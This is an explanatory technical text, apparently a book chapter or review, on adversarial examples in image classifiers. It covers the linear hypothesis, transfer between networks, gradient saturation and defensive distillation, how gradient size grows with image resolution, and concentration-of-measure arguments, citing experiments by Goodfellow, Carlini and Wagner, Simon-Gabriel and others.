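Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". They argued that training by following gradients goes more smoothly when units respond linearly. Engineers chose ReLU units, maxout units and LSTM units for sequences partly for this reason. They also tune the weights of sigmoid networks so that most units stay on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. If the resulting network is close to linear in its pixels, many small changes to the pixels should add up in its logits much as they do in logistic regression.

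Goodfellow and colleagues counted the success of the sign step as evidence for this view, but a curved function can also rise along its gradient. Their plot of logits against ε is a more direct test. They moved one image of a 4 forward and backward along the sign direction and recorded all ten logits of a maxout network. Each logit followed a few long straight segments. The network classified the image as a 4 only in a narrow range around the original. Further out, its wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε while the logits became more extreme. They concluded that adversarial images fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets scattered through the space.

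A network made of maxout units is piecewise linear along every line, so the plot's piecewise linearity is expected. The length of the segments is informative, but the plot shows them for only one digit. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's logit was mostly linear along such lines for 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On GoogLeNet, however, *Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling* (2015) found that the gradient changes as the image is altered toward a new label, and inferred that no simple linear relationship connects the original image to the altered one.

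The RBF network in the table served Goodfellow and colleagues as a contrast. RBF stands for radial basis function, and such a network compares the image with a stored centre μ for each class:

p = exp(−(x − μ)ᵀB(x − μ))

Here B is a matrix that makes the exponent negative everywhere except at μ. The output is close to 1 near μ and falls towards zero in every direction away from it, so confidence cannot keep growing along any direction. The step still made this network wrong on 55.4 per cent of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" in this limited sense. A system that rejects low-confidence answers would catch most of the mistakes.

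Random noise produced the same contrast without any attack. Goodfellow and colleagues fed the classifiers 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network erred on 98.35 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent in those answers. The linear softmax classifier erred on 59.8 per cent, and the RBF network on none. A nearly linear function should give confident answers far from its training data, since its values grow with distance.

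A deep network need not be this fragile. With enough hidden units, it can represent a function that stays constant around every training image and still gives different answers to different images, which a linear classifier cannot do. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attributed the fragility to the functions that training finds, and suspected a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack. They based this suspicion on their experience with deeper models that contain quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model curved enough to resist the attack ended with a high error on its training set. That might be due as much to the training methods of 2014 as to a real trade-off.

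### Why an altered image often fools a second network

Adversarial images often transfer: an image altered to fool one network also fools another, and the two networks often agree on the wrong label. The linear hypothesis can explain this because a perturbation doesn't have to match the second network's gradient exactly, and because, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training data. If every network instead had its own irregular pockets of error, transfer would be a strange coincidence.

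They tested the second idea by altering digits to fool a maxout network, then giving those digits to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. On the digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6 per cent of the time and the RBF network 16.0 per cent. Much of this difference arises because the softmax classifier makes more errors overall. When the maxout network and the shallow model were both wrong, they chose the same label in 84.6 per cent of cases for the softmax classifier and 54.3 per cent for the RBF network.

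The 84.6 per cent agreement supports the idea that deep and linear models share much of their sensitivity. The 54.3 per cent is harder to interpret. With nine wrong labels to choose from, even the RBF network agreed far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a strong linear component in its behaviour, but it could also mean that some digits resemble others, whatever the form of the model. They acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes that transfer.

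Transfer also limits how much combining networks helps. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. A step computed against the whole group gave an error rate of 91.1 per cent, and one computed against a single member still gave 87.9 per cent.

On ImageNet, transfer has been less consistent. The 2015 relabelling experiments found that images altered for GoogLeNet did not fool AlexNet, an earlier network. *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (2026) tests 1,000 ImageNet images altered by one step against Inception v3. Inception v3 classified 35.6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 88.2 per cent for Inception v2 and 83.5 per cent for a 152-layer network of the ResNet family. If all three networks were close to one common linear classifier, a step that damaged Inception v3's accuracy so much should have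 damaged the others' more than it did. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that images from multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than those from single-step attacks, which suggests that the extra steps partly exploit details of the network under attack.

### How a faint gradient closes a large logit gap

Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose row k is ∇z(k), and let e be the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. In matrix form, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

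g = Jᵀ(p − e)

When a classifier labels an image confidently, p is almost equal to e, so g is tiny even if the logits are very sensitive to the pixels.

With two classes and a logit gap of 10, the correct class has a probability of 99.995 per cent, and the entries of p − e are about −0.000045 and 0.000045. The gradient of the loss is therefore the gradient of the gap multiplied by about −0.000045. A step proportional to g would hardly move the image, but the sign step uses only the signs of g's entries, so it moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that narrows the gap.

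A colour photograph at a common ImageNet input size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the gap is linear over the step, the sign step lowers it by ε times the sum of its absolute slopes, which equals

ε × 150,528 × (average absolute slope)

With ε = 1/255, the first two factors multiply to about 590, so an average slope of 0.017 is enough to erase a gap of 10. With a slope that small, the gap depends very weakly on any one pixel. Changing one value from black to white moves the gap by 0.017, and changing it by one grey level moves the gap by less than 0.0001. If all the slopes have the same size, a random pattern of signs typically changes the gap by only about 0.026.

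The panda example can be used to roughly estimate the slopes in a real network. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Before the step, the probability of "gibbon" was at most 42.3 per cent, so the "panda" logit was higher by at least 0.3. After the step, the probability of "panda" was at most 0.7 per cent, so the "gibbon" logit was higher by at least 4.9. The step therefore changed the gap by more than 5. If the change was linear, the average slope was at least 0.005 per unit of GoogLeNet's input scale, which is within a factor of four of the slope in the worked example.

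In the worked example, doubling the step to 2/255 takes the gap past zero, from 10 to −10, so the network becomes exactly as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. The table shows the loss along this step, assuming the logits are exactly linear in the pixels.

| Part of the step taken | Logit gap | Probability of correct class | Loss | Rise in loss per unit of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
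| None | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| A quarter | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Three quarters | −5 | 0.7% | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| All | −10 | 0.005% | 10.00005 | 0.99995 |

The linear approximation to the loss at the original image predicts a rise of 20 × 0.000045, or about 0.0009. The true rise is about 10, roughly 11,000 times as large. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction only to 0.01. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is tiny at both ends of the step and peaks at one quarter in the middle, so we can't tell how much the loss will rise from its gradient and Hessian at the original image.

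As with logistic regression, all of this curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm, so it is not evidence against the linear hypothesis, which is about the logits. The table also shows why the change looks sudden in the probabilities alone. A quarter of the way along, the gap has halved, but the network's confidence has fallen by less than one percentage point.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

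The sign step uses the signs of a very small vector, and rounding can lose them. Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Above a logit gap of about 17, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, and its entry in p − e becomes zero. The rival's probability is then around 0.00000004, which can still be stored. The computed gradient therefore keeps the part that raises the rival's logit but loses the part that lowers the correct one, so some of its signs may be wrong. At a gap of about 100, the rival's probability rounds to zero as well. Every entry of g is then zero, so the sign step leaves the image unchanged, and an evaluator who doesn't notice this will count the network as robust.

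This happened with a well-known defence called defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, and removes the division when the network is in use. During training, the network learns logits about T times larger to make up for the division, so the softmax saturates once the division is removed. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that the method shrank input gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰ and presented this as lower sensitivity to changes in the input. When Carlini and Wagner trained such a network with T = 100, the absolute values of its logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation. In most cases the probabilities of the wrong classes rounded to zero.

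An attacker can rescale the logits freely, because dividing them all by the same positive number never changes which is largest. In a shorter paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The attack then produced the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4 per cent of MNIST digits, altering 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. In their longer paper, they noted that the sign step still failed on distilled networks after the same division, and they could not explain why. Rounding was evidently not the only obstacle. Training can also leave a network with a gradient that is large enough to use but points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker.

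Attackers can avoid saturation altogether by differentiating the logits. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and preferred one based on a difference of logits. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, the corresponding loss is

max z(k) − z(y), over the wrong classes k

This loss is the logit gap with its sign reversed. Its gradient is ∇z(k) − ∇z(y), where k is the strongest rival class, without the small factor p(k) that appears in the cross-entropy gradient. In exact arithmetic, the two losses give the same sign step when there are only two classes, but the steps can differ when there are more.

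The choice of loss matters more in a search that weighs the loss against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner minimised the size of δ plus a constant c times the loss. With cross-entropy, they measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial image, half a million times larger. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the end, where the loss term outweighs the size term and the search does little to keep the change small. On MNIST digits with randomly chosen target labels, the search always succeeded with either loss, but the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit difference.

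Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect of scale on a published CIFAR-10 defence. At the original scale of its logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, with no change to the network's answers, let the same attack find many more adversarial images. They also noted that a plain logit difference still depends on scale, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio, divides it by another difference:

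−(z(y) − max z(k)) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 2 and 1 with the first class correct, the value is −3/4, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it.

Croce and Hein ran a multi-step attack with automatic step sizes on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The models kept an average accuracy of 54.0 per cent when the attack used cross-entropy, 49.5 per cent with the logit difference and 48.5 per cent with the ratio. An evaluation with cross-entropy alone would have overstated average robustness by more than five percentage points. The error can be much larger for individual models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) lists among its lessons from broken defences that cross-entropy is difficult to optimise when logit differences are large.

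### One step and several steps on ImageNet

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the sign step on Inception v3, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The network classified about 78 per cent of the clean images correctly. The smallest step they tried, two grey levels (ε = 2), halved this accuracy. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where the perturbation also hides the content of the picture from people.

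A linear network would behave differently, since its logit gap would keep falling in proportion to ε. For the images that survive a step of two grey levels, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what happens further away. Most of these images still have harmful changes nearby, as the accuracies in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* show:

| Attack on Inception v3 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
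|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Several steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Several steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The least likely class is the one the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image. An attack towards it lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The multi-step attacks moved each pixel by one grey level per step and took 20 steps at ε = 16. At this ε, recomputing the gradient at each step towards the least likely class reduced accuracy from 29.5 to 0.7 per cent.

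The middle row is odd because several steps away from the correct class did little better than one step. Saturation could explain this, since the gradient of the loss for the correct class vanishes when the network is confident. But Inception v3 is normally trained with label smoothing, which rewards probabilities slightly below 1, so gradients of exactly zero seem unlikely. The network also does not always show this plateau. *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* reports that the same kind of attack reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 2.5 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for one step, so success rates from different implementations are evidently hard to compare.

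These rates also depend on which mistakes are counted. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and Kurakin and colleagues noted that an attack may only change the network's answer from one breed of sled dog to another. After one step towards the least likely class, the correct label was still among the network's five most probable labels for 55 to 60 per cent of the images.

Making a network give a particular wrong label in one step is much harder than making it give any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner took 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly and searched for the smallest ε at which a sign step worked. When any wrong label counted, one step worked for every image, at an average ε of 0.004, or about one grey level. When they chose the wrong label at random, one step worked for only 2 per cent of the images, at an average ε of 0.064, while several steps worked for 99 per cent,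 at an average of 0.01. In the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, one step failed on roughly 30 per cent of images even when any wrong label counted. At least part of the difference arises because Carlini and Wagner counted a success if any ε worked, whereas Kurakin and colleagues applied the same ε to every image.

### Standard networks and CLIP in 2026

Ordinary training still produces networks with no measurable resistance to adversarial images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a WideResNet, a common kind of convolutional network, that classified 94.78 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0 per cent. They used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks assembled by Croce and Hein that includes multi-step ascent on cross-entropy and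 on the logit ratio, so the result does not show how often a single sign step would succeed.

They also extended the old experiments with noise images. Starting from random noise, they followed the input gradient of a class's log-probability until the network was more than 90 per cent confident in that class. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images span. For the WideResNet, images of any one class spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class spanned about 10 by the same measure. The high figure partly reflects the starting noise, which already varies in every direction. Even so, it indicates that following the gradient can turn almost any kind of noise image into one the network classifies confidently.

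CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, behaves similarly, though it isn't trained on a fixed set of classes. It scores an image and a caption by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A natural photograph that fits a short caption typically scores about 0.3, and white noise about 0.25. By following the gradient from noise, Salvatore and colleagues produced images that scored at least 0.6. For the version of CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder, these images spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a caption of random letters gave the same result as a real one. These searches started from noise and had no limit on how far they could move, so they don't show how often one small step changes CLIP's answer for a photograph.

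Salvatore and colleagues use these dimensions to explain adversarial images. They argue that if the region a network assigns to "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any photograph must lie close to it. They support this with a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 images. As the ellipsoid's dimension grows from low to full, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, roughly four times the length of a full sign step at 8/255. The toy model therefore brings the other class closer but not within the attacker's budget, and the rest of the explanation has to come from the direction of the gradient.

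## The same images at higher resolution, and how the gradient grows with the number of pixels

To first order, a gradient sign step raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, which is the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixels. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on how fast the individual derivatives shrink as the number of pixels grows. MNIST and ImageNet differ in much more than size, so comparing them cannot settle this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead used the same CIFAR-10 images at several sizes, enlarging them from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a square block. This raises the input dimension from 3,072 to as many as 196,608 without adding any information.

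For each image size, they trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Every network had eight convolutional layers and the same number of weights. For larger pictures, they spread the filters out so that each filter covered about the same part of the scene. They then ran multi-step ascent on test images with a budget of 0.08 per cent of the pixel range, or a fifth of a grey level.

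Accuracy on clean images was the same at all four sizes. The average L1 norm of the gradient grew linearly with √d, which rises eightfold from the smallest size to the largest, and the attack changed the predicted labels of more images as the norm grew. Multi-step adversarial training slowed this growth. Larger training budgets slowed it further, at first with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the norm barely depended on image size. At any given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every size, as if they first shrank each image back to 32 pixels a side.

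### Weights that shrink too slowly

We can derive the √d from a single neuron that adds up weighted pixels, o = w·x. Before training, standard software draws the weights at random with mean zero and variance 1/d, so that the typical size of the output doesn't depend on d. If the pixel values have a variance of about 1, each of the d products wᵢxᵢ has a variance of about 1/d, and their sum has a variance of about 1.

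Weights drawn from a bell curve with this variance have an average absolute value of about 0.8/√d. A sign step makes every term push the output the same way, so it changes o by

ε Σ|wᵢ| ≈ ε × d × 0.8/√d = 0.8 ε√d

The terms that come from the picture mostly cancel, so o stays the same size while the effect of the step grows. In the εmn argument of 2014, the size of the weights was fixed, so the predicted effect grew in proportion to d.

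When the extra pixels are only copies, the sum of the absolute weights does not have to grow even as fast as √d. A network could average each b by b block of copies and then apply the weights it would use on the small picture. Each copy would get 1/b² of the original weight, so the sum of the absolute weights would not change. The table compares the change in o after a sign step in the three cases, starting from the same neuron at 32 pixels a side.

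| Pixels per side | d | Weights keep their size | Standard initialisation | Network averages the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 44ε | 44ε | 44ε |
| 64 | 12,288 | 177ε | 88ε | 44ε |
| 128 | 49,152 | 708ε | 177ε | 44ε |
| 256 | 196,608 | 2,830ε | 354ε | 44ε |

Larger pictures are no easier to attack only if the average derivative falls as 1/d, where d is the number of pixels, but standard initialisation makes it fall only as 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that this holds for every Lp norm if the attack budget allows the same typical change per pixel at each image size. Starting with smaller weights does not work, because the signal would shrink from layer to layer and a deep network could not learn.

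Averaging inside the network makes it somewhat more robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared layers that average neighbouring values with layers that shrink the picture by skipping positions, training 20 networks of each design on CIFAR-10 at its original size. The averaging networks were more robust, with similar accuracy. They were still more vulnerable than the theory predicts, since their gradients were about ten times as large after training as at initialisation.

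### The theorem for deep ReLU networks

In a deep network, the derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths between them. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU unit along it is on, and zero otherwise. Deep ReLU networks usually start with a weight variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. The factor of 2 makes up for the half of the units that are off.

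Consider a fully connected network with d pixels and two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units. A pixel reaches a logit by n₁n₂ paths. If we square the sum over paths and average over the random weights, the products of two different paths average to zero, which leaves one squared product per path. Each layer contributes a factor of 2 divided by its number of inputs, times the chance of one half that the unit is on. The average squared derivative is therefore

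n₁n₂ × (1/d) × (1/n₁) × (1/n₂) = 1/d

The widths of the hidden layers cancel and only d remains. Each derivative has a typical size of 1/√d, and the L1 norm grows as √d, however deep or wide the network is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for convolutional networks too, under six assumptions:

- Each ReLU unit is off half of the time, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path passes through a layer twice.
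- The weights have mean zero and the variance given above.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Two weights on connections that leave the same unit or pixel are uncorrelated.
- The paths from every pixel pass through units with the same numbers of inputs.

The second and sixth assumptions describe how the network is connected, which training doesn't change (in a convolutional network the sixth holds only approximately, because of the picture's edges). Training breaks the three assumptions about the weights, because it adjusts all the weights together to fit the same data, and the first assumption is not guaranteed to hold afterwards. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks even before training, because their shortcut connections have no random weights. It therefore explains only the gradients before training, and the evidence that they grow with √d in trained networks is experimental.

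### The gradient norm as a predictor of vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether the size of the gradient predicts how easily an attack succeeds. They trained many networks of one convolutional design on CIFAR-10 at its original size. They trained some with a penalty on the L1 or L2 norm of the gradient, some on single-step or multi-step attacks, and some with a penalty on the differences between the logits' gradients, and they varied the strength of each method. They then used multi-step ascent at 0.5 per cent of the pixel range to measure each network's vulnerability, the share of images whose label an attack can change.

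The networks' vulnerability, plotted against their average gradient norm, fell almost on a single curve regardless of how they were trained. Other attacks, including single-step ones, gave higher or lower vulnerability but nearly the same relation. Networks trained on multi-step attacks also had about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained with a plain gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect.

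The budget in this test was about 1.3 grey levels, a sixth of the common 8/255, and a tangent plane is more accurate over a shorter distance. Even at the smaller budget used on the enlarged pictures, the gradient at the original image was on average about half as large as the gradients around it, so the attack raised the loss by about twice the linear prediction.

The gradient norm is also a fair measure only between networks whose logits have similar scales, as the vanishing gradients of defensive distillation showed.

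On the enlarged pictures, after about 50 passes through the data, gradient norms on training images fell steadily and stopped depending on picture size, even without adversarial training. The norms on test images rose as training went on, and they grew with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation when they are evaluated away from the training images.

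The softmax partly explains this without any such return. Networks become nearly certain of their training images, which shrinks the factor p − e in the gradient even if the logits are no flatter there. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack also changed the predicted labels of more test images as training continued. Over the same period, test accuracy kept improving while the cross-entropy on test images got worse. Stopping training when that loss was lowest made the networks less vulnerable but also somewhat less accurate.

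### Concentration of measure

Others have looked for the cause in the data. They start from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional shapes, nearly all points lie close to any region that fills a reasonable share of the shape.

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a cap around the pole that covers 1 per cent of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator's plane. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share starts at only about 0.10. Each coordinate of a random point there has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so almost the whole surface lies near the equator and a short step from the cap.

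Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, apply this to a classifier that has to distinguish two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. If it misclassifies a given share of the inner sphere, the errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap. For any network, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is therefore at most about a constant divided by √n, where n is the dimension and the constant depends only on the error rate.

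In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gradient ascent that stayed on the inner sphere still found misclassified points, on average 0.18 from its random starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a classifier can avoid errors entirely on this problem. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with squared units on the same 50 million points and confirmed from its formula that it classified both spheres perfectly. When they trained the same design on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random samples, but more than half of the 500 coefficients defining its boundary were wrong, and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method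 gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a limit that covers perfect classifiers as well. They place images in a cube in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The remaining labels then fill at least half. The points further than an L2 distance ε from them take up at most about

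exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

of the volume. At ε = 1.74, the length of a full sign step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, this is about seven millionths. The formula does not contain the number of pixels, while the diagonal of the cube grows as its square root, so in larger pictures the same result takes an ever smaller change per pixel.

These statements are about volume, and a point chosen uniformly from the cube is a picture of random noise. To apply them to a real class of images, Shafahi and colleagues multiply the safe volume by U, the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. If U is close to 1, almost every image in the class has an adversarial example nearby.

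### Real images do not fill the cube

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to the geometric account because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. They add that higher resolution should intuitively make classification easier, since the correlation between pixels increases with resolution. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) raises the related problem that the natural images of a class may all lie in the middle of the region a network assigns to it, far from the boundary, where most of the region's volume is.

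Gilmer and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors. They cut the space across the direction in which digits vary most, which gave a set that contains 1 per cent of the digits and lies at an L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits on average. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits allows errors to lie roughly five times as far away as this network's did. A cut across a direction in which digits hardly vary gave a set that contained only one digit in 10,000 but lay at an average distance of 0.084. This is another form of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary.

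Shafahi and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues for images enlarged by copying pixels. They replaced each pixel of MNIST digits with a b by b block, and proved that the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b. The image's L2 norm also grows by a factor of b, so the fundamental limit on the change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary networks still became far more fragile on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the training process. After adversarial training, networks for images 56 and 112 pixels wide tolerated about two and four times the L2 change that the 28-pixel network did, in line with the proof.

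Shafahi and colleagues still attribute some of the differences between datasets to the data. CIFAR-10 images and digits enlarged to 56 pixels a side have almost the same number of input values, 3,072 and 3,136, but networks for CIFAR-10 are much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They explain this by the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U. Their evidence suggests that an image's content matters more than its number of pixels, though photographs also differ from digits in how hard they are to classify.

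### Photographs at four resolutions

Copying pixels is an artificial way to enlarge an image, because a real photograph at higher resolution contains extra detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (June 2026) shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Their three collections contained vegetable seeds, 30 kinds of food, and pictures made by ten image generators, which the networks had to classify by generator. Combining the three collections and four sizes with four network designs, each undefended or with one of three defences, gave 192 networks. For each network, they measured how large the mean squared change per pixel value had to be for multi-step ascent to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

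The change needed to alter a network's answer almost always shrank as resolution rose. Between 64 and 400 pixels, it fell about sixfold on the food pictures and more than twentyfold on the generated ones for the most robust network at each size. An undefended MobileNet, a small convolutional network, changed its answer on food pictures at a typical change of 0.9 grey levels per value at the lowest resolution and 0.17 at the highest.

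The √d law can be checked against these figures. If the logits' gradients keep the same L2 norm at every size, as the theorem for untrained networks has it, then an L2 change of fixed length should close a given logit gap. The mean squared change would then fall in proportion to the number of pixels, or 39-fold. The networks trained without a defence vary widely around that value:

| Network | Fall on food pictures | Fall on generated pictures |
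|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28-fold | 92-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 8-fold | 132-fold |
| EfficientNet | 14-fold | 8-fold |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 7-fold | 26-fold |

The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but its rate does not match the theory closely. Even a close match would not show which of the two explanations is right, because concentration of measure with a constant U also predicts a fixed L2 length and therefore a 39-fold fall.

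Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore tested the assumption about U. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box that contains all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and wrote it as exp(−λd). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. Even the lower value makes U at least about 10 to the power 1,067, so a bound that multiplies seven millionths by U is too large to be informative. The exact figures are uncertain, because the estimate relied on many altered copies of each image and a few hundred originals can hardly show the full variety of a class, but U is so large that this uncertainty barely affects the conclusion.

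The data must also be confined to such a small volume for a robust classifier to exist, according to a theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal that the study builds on. Higher resolution thus moves the data further from the assumptions of the inevitability proofs, while networks become easier to fool. This counts against concentration of measure as the explanation and suggests looking for the cause in the classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, however, leave the question open. A robust classifier also requires well-separated classes, and they consider separation generally intractable to check for real images.

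Results from one of their networks, a CLIP encoder, suggest that the initial weights are not the only cause within the classifier. The encoder was pretrained and frozen, and it received every picture resized to 224 pixels a side, so its weights and input dimension stayed the same. The change needed to fool it still fell sevenfold on food pictures as their original resolution rose. This is probably because an attacker who controls only 64 by 64 pixels can make only coarse patterns after resizing, and controlling more pixels allows fine ones too.

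Adversarial training did not remove the effect in this study, though it nearly did with copied pixels. The most robust network on food pictures, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, still lost most of its tolerance between 64 and 400 pixels. This may be because each training attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network, so a fragile network was trained only on very small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with fixed perturbation budgets, shrinking about 80,000 ImageNet photographs from 256 pixels a side. Adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking them would have made the defence worse.

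## Networks with random weights, where one gradient step provably changes the answer

The √d law describes the size of the gradient in a network before training, but a large gradient alone does not guarantee a changed answer. The logit gap must also be small relative to the gradient, and the gradient must stay roughly the same along the whole step. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that all three conditions hold in an untrained network with random weights.

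Their network has d inputs, one layer of m hidden units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x), summed over the hidden units j

Here ψ is the activation function, for example ReLU. The entries of each weight vector wⱼ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, so wⱼ has a length of about 1. Each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign of f is the network's answer, so f is a logit and its absolute value is the logit gap. In this section, gradient and curvature mean those of f, not of a loss. The input x is any fixed vector of length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The inputs have no correct labels, so an adversarial perturbation is any change much shorter than x that flips the sign of f.

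### Why the function is almost flat

The output is a sum of m terms, each of size about 1 and with a random sign, divided by √m. The sum typically has size about √m, so the output typically has size about 1, whatever m and d are.

The gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ ψ′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ

The cross terms average to zero, as in the derivation of the √d law, so the squared length of the gradient is close to the average of ψ′², which is again a constant. With ReLU, half of the units are on, and the typical output and the length of the gradient are both √½, or about 0.71.

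The second derivative of f along a direction u of length 1 is

(1/√m) Σ aⱼ (wⱼ·u)² ψ″(wⱼ·x)

Each wⱼ·u is about 1/√d because wⱼ points in a random direction. Its square is about 1/d, and so is the whole sum. The Hessian's norm is larger because it is the curvature in the worst direction. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d, and the largest of that many Gaussian values is about √d times the typical one. The norm is therefore about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Over a distance r, the gradient changes by at most about r/√d, which is negligible when r is much smaller than √d.

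The table gives rough values for d = 10,000 and a smooth activation shaped like ReLU, ignoring constants and logarithms in the curvature.

| Quantity | Grows as | Value at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | √d | 100 |
| Output | constant | 0.7 |
| Length of the gradient | constant | 0.7 |
| Curvature in the worst direction | 1/√d | 0.01 |
| Gradient step that brings the output to zero | constant | 1 |
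| Change in output after a random step of length 1 | 1/√d | 0.007 |

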